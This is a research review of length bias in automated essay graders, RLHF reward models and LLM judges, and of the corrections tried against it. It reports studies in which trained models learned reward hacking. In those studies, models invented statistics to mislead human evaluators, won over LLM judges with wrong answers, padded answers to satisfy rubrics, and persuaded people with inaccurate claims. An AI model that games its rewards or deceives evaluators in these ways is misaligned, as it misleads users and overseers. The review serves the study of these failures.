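The graders differed widely in how often they raised an essay's score after text was added. One network did so for only 9 percent of the essays, another for about half, and a grader based on BERT for 37 percent, even though its designers had used shuffled and off-topic essays to make it more robust. Some additions were plainly false, such as "Water is made of chlorine." On four of the eight exam questions, two of the graders raised the scores of about half the essays containing such false statements.

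BABEL could still fool some of these programs. In one example, the five graders gave the same nonsense essay 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Singla and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of length by adding text to essays and either letting them grow or keeping their length the same. When the essays could grow, about 12 percent more of them gained points if the new text came at the start, and about 7 percent more if it came at the end. In the middle, the difference was only about 2 percent. This suggests that length helped, but keeping an essay the same length presumably meant cutting some of the student's writing, so the essays that grew may have done better partly because they kept more of their original content.

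Length can't be the whole explanation. The network that raised the scores of about half the essays with added text also raised the scores of 54 percent of those with sentences removed. A grader that rewarded only length would have lowered nearly all of the shortened essays' scores. This network seems to have responded to changes without distinguishing improvements from damage.

All five graders are older than today's large language models, which would probably detect that a fact about baby pandas doesn't belong in an essay about computers. A harder test for these models would be to pad the essay by repeating the student's reasons in new words. If a model scored the padded essay higher than the original, we could attribute the difference to length or style, because the argument would be the same.

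## What happens when language models are trained to please judges who favour length?

Models trained this way write longer answers, and in one early experiment almost all of the reward they gained came from the extra length. Later experiments found a more serious problem: training can raise judges' approval without making the answers any more accurate. Length is not always the cause, since in one experiment the wrong answers that fooled the judge got shorter.

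### From a slight preference to much longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the role of length at each stage of RLHF, using three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the better answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful, and the first counted as better.

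For each set, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a version of Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model predicted correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
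| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, judges preferred the longer answer barely more than half the time, whereas the longer argument won 77 percent of the time in UKPConvArg. But the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length when it compared eight answers to the same question, and training then more than doubled the average answer length.

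To find out how a slight imbalance could have such a large effect, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently the reward model predicted each training pair. It gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, so it had learned little from those pairs. In most of the pairs it predicted confidently, judges had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, they had usually preferred the shorter one. The reward model seems to have learned to favour length from a minority of easy pairs and then applied that preference everywhere.

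They also removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused those two reward models to favour length. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so something else in that data must have caused the model to favour long replies. Without the imbalance, the WebGPT reward model also predicted only 52.6 percent of pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

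### How much of the reward came from length

The last row of the table comes from comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens each and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. Any remaining gain must have come from the model writing longer answers.

Suppose a reward model gives every 100-token answer a score of 0 and every 200-token answer a score of 1. If training raises the share of 200-token answers from 20 to 80 percent, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Answers of each length still score the same as before, so length explains the whole gain. The real result on WebGPT was close to this. The average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

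The 2 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. So Singhal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. Length then explained 85 percent of the reward gain instead of 98 percent. On Stack, length explained less than half of the gain with either penalty, possibly because the answers were already near the maximum length before training.

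Reward "explained by length" may still be reward for content. A 200-token answer may contain a fact that a 100-token answer leaves out, and this method would attribute the reward for that fact to length.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward models and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |n / L − 1|

Here n is the answer's length in tokens and L is the target. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and one of 117 tokens scores 0.75, regardless of content.

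Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the resulting answers with those of the model before RLHF. For comparison, the researchers also took the original model, had it write eight answers to each question and kept the longest:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
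| Longest of eight answers, no further training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons won, so 50 percent means no improvement. A reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preference pairs.

The bottom row shows that length alone does not explain the annotators' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time. Rewarding length must have changed the answers in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. When they removed the penalty, the model won less often on all three sets, even though its answers got longer on WebGPT and RLCD.

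The experiment shows that rewarding length can raise ratings, but not that the extra tokens themselves impressed the judges. On Stack, the model trained with the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, and the annotators preferred these shorter answers to the 257-token answers from ordinary RLHF 57 percent of the time.

### People approving more wrong answers

None of this shows whether the answers were correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers and compared people's verdicts on the model's answers before and after RLHF.

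In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

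For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The other was trained on people's evaluations of arguments in this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

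| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only the questions that both versions got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

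The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But three minutes was very little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is about 3,700 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors.

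The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one example, about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

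Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards caused the change. The study doesn't isolate the effect of length. Longer arguments may have helped in the reading task, but the programming reward depended only on passing two tests, so writing a longer program could not raise it. The model's wrong programs still fooled people more often after training, partly because they were harder to read.

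### Convincing an LLM judge without getting more right

The models that Wen and colleagues trained are small and now old. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used newer models, this time with a language model as the judge, and found a larger gap between approval and truth.

Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The model answered each training problem four times, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted and less likely to produce the kind it had rejected. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou told the model to reply in a short fixed format and switched off its longer reasoning.

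After two rounds of training, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems. The judge accepted 94 percent of the answers, up from 72 percent before training, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent.

Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
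| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 76% | 92% |
| A larger Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 57% | 77% |
| All of the first three together | 44% | 55% |

If the model had only learned a quirk of its own judgment, the other judges' verdicts should not have changed much. The judges evidently rely on some of the same signs that a solution is correct. Zhou also used the combined verdict of three judges as the reward, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 percent to 73 percent.

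Length did not cause this, at least in the Qwen runs, because the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before. These answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma as both writer and judge, and got different results. In three runs, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and many more answers reached the maximum length. In the other two, approval did not rise and the answers did not become much longer. Longer answers therefore accompanied the problem with Gemma, but the experiment doesn't show whether they contributed to it.

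Using the judge's verdict as the reward caused this. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for getting the final number right, with the same method and data, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

A little algebra shows which models are most at risk. The gap between the judge's approval and the truth is

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × F − accuracy × M

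where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of correct answers that it rejects. F can't be more than 1, so the gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy. A model that is right 20 percent of the time can be overrated by up to 80 points, but one that is right 90 percent of the time can be overrated by at most 10. The danger is greatest on problems that the model mostly gets wrong, which are often the ones its developers most want it to improve on.

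Selection can have the same effect without training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge its own programs. With one program per problem, the judge's approval exceeded the share that passed the real tests by 20 points. When the judge picked the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

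Telling the judge to recompute the solution did not help much, since it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong maths answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's cut this to about 1 percent. This method only works if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

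*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models can earn high scores that don't reflect better answers even when the judge they are trained against reasons before giving its verdict.

### Rewarding an answer for covering more points

Most questions people ask, unlike maths problems, don't have one correct answer. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one specific question. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This should leave less room for the judge to favour length, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that answers still grew much longer.

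A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, and in others it was GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no influence on the training.

With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress was false. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, and that share rose to 65 percent during training. Typically, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or it covered the right topic without making the required claim. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

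A better judge did not solve the problem, though, because the rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as a list of at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. They put less than 9 percent on avoiding faults such as false statements. A model can therefore score higher by adding another point than by checking the ones it has already made.

The panel rated the medical answers from the run with the stronger judge, this time without seeing the rubrics. The ratings run from 1 to 7:

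| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78 percent when it didn't.

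The instructions for the second comparison may have influenced this result. The panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it makes a verdict against the longer answers more likely. The ratings of factual correctness also come from language models, not doctors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question at eight points during training. Answers that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44). They also tended to make more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Longer answers can therefore mislead a reader more often even when each claim is as reliable as before. If one claim in ten is false, going from 10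 claims to 30 raises the number of errors from one to three.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a cause. The rubrics probably encouraged extra content, which made the answers longer and introduced more errors. Testing whether length itself earned any reward would require changing only the judge's preference for length. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that could be used this way. It adds a known bias to an LLM judge so that researchers can see when training starts to exploit it.

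### Persuading with more facts

A longer text can persuade people because it contains more claims, and those claims don't have to be true. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that test whether language models can change people's political opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 UK adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or providing facts and evidence.

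Providing facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Under this strategy, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies to compare.

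Because the strategies were assigned at random, the instruction to use facts must have caused the extra persuasion. We can be less sure that the number of claims caused it, since the instruction may also have changed the model's tone or choice of arguments. Another result suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. With open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain.

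The researchers call the number of claims "information density", but they count claims per conversation, not per word. A conversation with 25 claims will usually be longer than one with 10, so the measure doesn't fully separate claims from length. To separate them, an experiment would have to compare texts of equal length that make different numbers of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Participants persuaded by the amount of evidence were therefore more likely to have been given false evidence.

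*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes closer to testing length directly. When the researchers limited how fast a language model could reply and how much it could write, it lost its advantage over expert human persuaders. The advantage therefore came from the amount of text, the speed or both. The limits also reduced the number of claims the model could make, which predicted persuasion among the human persuaders too. This makes claims a more likely explanation than words alone, although the limits reduced both.

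A language model can be persuasive even when it argues for a wrong answer. In the four experiments combined in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models succeeded 81 percent of the time when arguing for a correct answer and 78 percent when arguing for a wrong one, which was not a significant difference. People who were already confident of the correct answer were harder to mislead. These figures compare correct answers with wrong ones and don't show whether longer arguments worked better.

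Accuracy can make more of a difference when the model is required to be accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to use only true claims when arguing for or against conspiracy theories. When they argued for the theories, they raised belief by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than in earlier experiments without this rule. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points. Part of the drop in persuasion came from models refusing to argue for a conspiracy in about 15 percent of the conversations where they were asked to. In the rest, they could still mislead people somewhat by presenting accurate facts deceptively.

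### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers sometimes deserve their higher ratings. In Zhou's experiments, Qwen3 solved only about 21 percent of the maths problems when it had to answer briefly, but 84 percent of a related set when it could write out its reasoning. With the reasoning written out, the judge also overrated it by only about 9 points after self-training, instead of 74. The extra text helped because the model used it to work out the answer, and padding a finished answer to the same length would not have helped in that way.

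More reasoning makes bad arguments more persuasive, but it can also help a reader correct a mistake. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models answered a question and then received a rebuttal with full reasoning, partial reasoning or only a different answer. Fuller rebuttals changed the models' answers more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But the models were always less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, and fuller rebuttals led them to correct more of their mistakes. Here too, the amount of reasoning and the amount of text increased together, so the result doesn't show that length caused the benefit.

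The results of Mahmoud and colleagues are also less one-sided on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. During training, the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so some of the new material was evidently what physicians wanted. The panel of judges without rubrics still rated the longer answers slightly lower overall, at 4.41 compared with 4.64, and marked them down for factual correctness. But among the questions where the comparisons with and without rubrics both produced a winner, the trained model won both about 35 percent of the time.

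## Does correcting for length solve the problem?

Correcting for length can stop language models from writing ever longer answers, often without lowering their scores, but it doesn't make a judge better at telling true claims from false ones. It can also cause new problems. In one experiment, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, more confident and less accurate. Some newer reward models, whose developers tried to remove a bias toward long answers, now score short wrong answers higher than long correct ones.

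### Comparing texts as if they were equally long

The simplest correction is to compare only texts of similar length, as IBM did for IBM-EviConv. Judges then can't rely much on length, but they can still respond to tone, layout and invented detail. For example, they could still prefer the long argument about summer to a sound reply of the same length.

Developers can also balance the training data so that longer answers win only half the time. Singhal and colleagues did this, but their WebGPT reward model then did little better than guessing. Balancing discards pairs in which the longer answer won because it gave an additional good reason, as well as pairs in which it won because of padding.

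For benchmarks, researchers can adjust the result afterwards. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model and reports how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a version that estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. A simplified form of the calculation is

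log-odds of winning = model's advantage + effect of the difference in length

A regression estimates both terms from many comparisons, and the researchers then set the second term, for length, to zero. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.4, and the regression estimates that longer answers contributed 0.6. Without the length term, the model's log-odds are −0.2, so its length-controlled win rate is 45 percent.

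The adjustment makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by writing longer answers. But if longer answers win because they contain more useful facts, the regression will count some of that real improvement as length bias.

### Charging for length during training

Developers can also subtract a fixed amount per token from the reward. In the earlier example, where the reward model gives a bonus of 0.001 per token, subtracting 0.001 per token would cancel the bonus, and training would leave the average length unchanged. But nobody knows the size of the bonus in a real reward model, and it may differ between kinds of questions.

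Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, identify another problem with subtracting a length penalty. A model can raise its reward by writing less without doing the task any better, because even a wrong answer scores higher when it is shorter. In their experiments, these penalties quickly shortened answers but lowered the task reward at every strength the researchers tried.

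Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward instead. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. GR3 changes each answer's reward to

reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Here is how the two methods would treat four answers to a maths problem in a group that averages 1,000 tokens, using an α of 0.33, the value that Li and colleagues chose for maths:

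| Answer | Original reward | After subtracting 0.25 per 1,000 tokens | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |

With subtraction, a model that can't solve a problem still gains by giving up early, whereas with rescaling it gains only if it gets the answer right. The formula also uses the group's average length, so hard problems that need long answers get a larger length allowance than easy ones.

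Rescaling protects less well when answers can earn partial rewards. GRPO measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer in a group earns the same low reward before rescaling, say 0.1, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Differences in length then matter as much as they would among excellent answers.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with and without rescaling. They tested them on AlpacaEval with length control and on Arena-Hard-Auto, where an LLM judge also compares answers but the researchers made no correction for length:

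| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
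| Qwen3-8B, rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Standard training also produced most of that gain, so the main benefit of rescaling was that the model improved without writing more.

Standard training raised the smaller model's score by 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lowered it by 6 on AlpacaEval. The benchmarks use different questions, but AlpacaEval's length control probably explains much of the difference.

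For chat, the researchers used an α of only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.0013 of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. They calculated the reward from how far an answer's score was above or below that of a reference answer, using an S-shaped curve that flattens near 1. For an answer level with the reference, one more point from the reward model adds 0.23 to the reward. For an answer already six points ahead, another point adds only 0.0016, barely more than the penalty for being twice the average length. The penalty should therefore have little effect until the answers are good, which fits what happened in training, where answers first got longer and then shorter again.

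Both chat scores come from LLM judges, so they don't show that the shorter answers were more accurate. The maths results are better evidence, because each problem has a known answer. On the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 39.4 percent before training, with answers averaging 14,032 tokens. Standard training raised the score to 44.7 percent with 12,540 tokens, and training with rescaling raised it to 46.9 percent with 8,582. Most of those tokens are the model's working, so the result shows that the model could reason more briefly, but not how it would argue a case to a reader. On programming tasks, rescaling also shortened the same model's answers, but its scores were slightly lower than with standard training.

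### Changing what the reward model responds to

A penalty leaves the reward model's preference for length in place and is meant to outweigh it. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a reward model from learning such preferences. They distinguished preferences that depend on the prompt, such as a preference for answers that address the question, from those that don't, such as a preference for long answers or bullet points.

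As Lamparth and colleagues describe the method, it adds training pairs that include answers written for other prompts and, by rule, always labels those answers as the losers. For example, if the question was about compost, a 300-word essay about summer would lose to a 20-word answer about compost. The winner in such pairs may be longer or shorter, so a reward model has to learn to judge whether an answer fits the question.

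The guarantee that this removes the influence of length depends on both the labelling rule and an assumed causal diagram. The rule is sensible for most questions, but it only trains the reward model to detect relevance. The long argument about summer is relevant to a question about summer, so its false premise would not count against it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected reward models after training. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, from which its last step computes the score. The researchers averaged these lists for long correct answers to maths problems, did the same for short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p that roughly represents length. They then removed each text's component along p before the reward model computed its score:

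corrected list = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the original list and p has length 1. This requires little data, no retraining, and no knowledge of how the score depends on length.

They applied the method to five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. These are some of the correlations between reward and length before and after correction. The last two rows average the size of the correlation across all five models, ignoring its sign, and compare only answers to the same prompt:

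| Reward model and texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Older DeBERTa model, varied texts | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Recent Skywork model built on Llama, varied texts | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| All five models, AlpacaEval prompts | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All five models, maths problems | 0.076 | 0.007 |

The correction had little effect on accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the reward models each picked one of 64 answers to a maths problem, the picks were correct 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1. Before testing on AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers.

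The Skywork model had been giving long correct answers to maths problems rewards that were too low, so a successful correction had to raise the rewards of some long texts. The rise in its correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the correction failed. The correlation was positive even before the correction, perhaps because the longer texts in the varied collection were often better. A positive correlation doesn't prove that a model rewards length for its own sake.

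Correlations can also mislead when they mix answers to different questions. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to a 100-word and a 200-word answer to an easy question, and 5 points each to a 500-word and a 600-word answer to a hard question. Length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same question. But a regression across all four answers gives a slope of about 0.0094 points per word. If a developer subtracts that amount for each word, the longer answer to each question scores almost a point less than the shorter one.

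Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter ones. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. RLHF depends on comparisons within a prompt, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers training makes more likely.

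### When the correction goes too far

Length corrections can hurt on questions that need long answers. Fein and colleagues tested for this with three answers to each maths problem: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

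The older DeBERTa model usually picked the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short, so it was responding to length more than to correctness. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem and picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for wordy answers and evidently overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short correct answers in both cases.

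Padding a correct answer to 477 words makes it worse, so a reader might reasonably prefer the short version. But the reward models were comparing a correct answer with a wrong one, and the extra words shouldn't have been enough to make the wrong one score higher.

According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) also found that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and lead to worse results.

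Experiments by Li and colleagues show two ways this can happen when a model has to reason at length. One is a fixed limit on answer length. A small model trained to keep its answers under 4,000 tokens solved 32.5 percent of difficult competition problems, compared with 41.0 percent after standard training. On an easier set, where few problems need such long answers, the two methods performed almost equally well, with standard training slightly ahead.

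The other comes from a penalty based on how unusual an answer's length is for its group. On easy problems, a model's answers are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens can make one an outlier and greatly reduce its reward. A model trained this way learned to skip steps. Its accuracy on the easier problems was 60.5 percent with the stronger version of the penalty, compared with 87.2 percent after standard training. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of muddled trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

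### A penalty that made a model overconfident

Even a correction that shortens answers by a modest amount can change them in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with the same Skywork reward model that Fein and colleagues had found to mark down long correct answers. They used GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

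They tried a λ of 0, 4 and 8, and trained the model four times at each setting with different random seeds. At the strongest setting, an answer that was 34 tokens shorter gained 2.7 points. These are the average results without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
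| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

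Training without the penalty left the model's confidence and accuracy where they were, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads training to exploit another. They argue that the model could no longer gain from length, so training shifted it towards sounding confident.

The explanation is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it lower. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. With a length penalty, dropping the hedge can raise the score both by making the answer shorter and by making it sound more certain.

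But the experiment doesn't show that the shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. The pressure to write less may have harmed the answers directly, and the extra confidence may have been a side effect. The result also comes from only one small model and one reward model. The experiment used a subtracted length penalty, the kind that did badly in Li and colleagues' experiments. Nobody seems to have measured confidence and factual accuracy in the same way for a chat model trained with GR3.

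### Why a fixed set of test texts can't settle it

Most researchers check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed collection of texts before and after. They may measure how often the model ranks the better text first, or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved, even if the researchers know the true quality of every text.

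The proof works because training starts from a particular language model and makes some of that model's usual answers more common. If the model's short answers also tend to be its confident ones, rewarding shorter answers will make it more confident. In another model, short answers may be no more confident than long ones, and the same reward will not change its confidence. The test texts are the same in both cases and contain no information about which model a developer will train.

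A simplified version of their example shows this with numbers. Every answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality really matters. The reward model adds up all three:

score = length + confidence + quality

The correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality. If the three features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, is 1, the correction changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length. Four starting models then give four different results:

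| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test texts are identical in all four rows, so every test score is identical too.

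The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible compromise between reward and drift, which real training may not do. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that no feature merely duplicates the others, and that each one can vary while the rest stay the same. That last condition may not hold for real text. For instance, a very short answer can't contain 50 exclamation marks. The test texts must also be independent of the starting model. If researchers drew them from that model's own answers, changing the model would change the test, and this argument would no longer apply.

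The proof shows that a good test result can't guarantee that a correction will succeed. It doesn't show how often good results are misleading, and it may still be reasonable to reject a correction because it fails a fixed test.

Lamparth and colleagues also define substitution broadly, as any change in another irrelevant feature when quality doesn't improve. If long answers tended to be confident, removing the reward for length would make the model's answers less confident. Their definition counts that as substitution, although many developers would welcome it.

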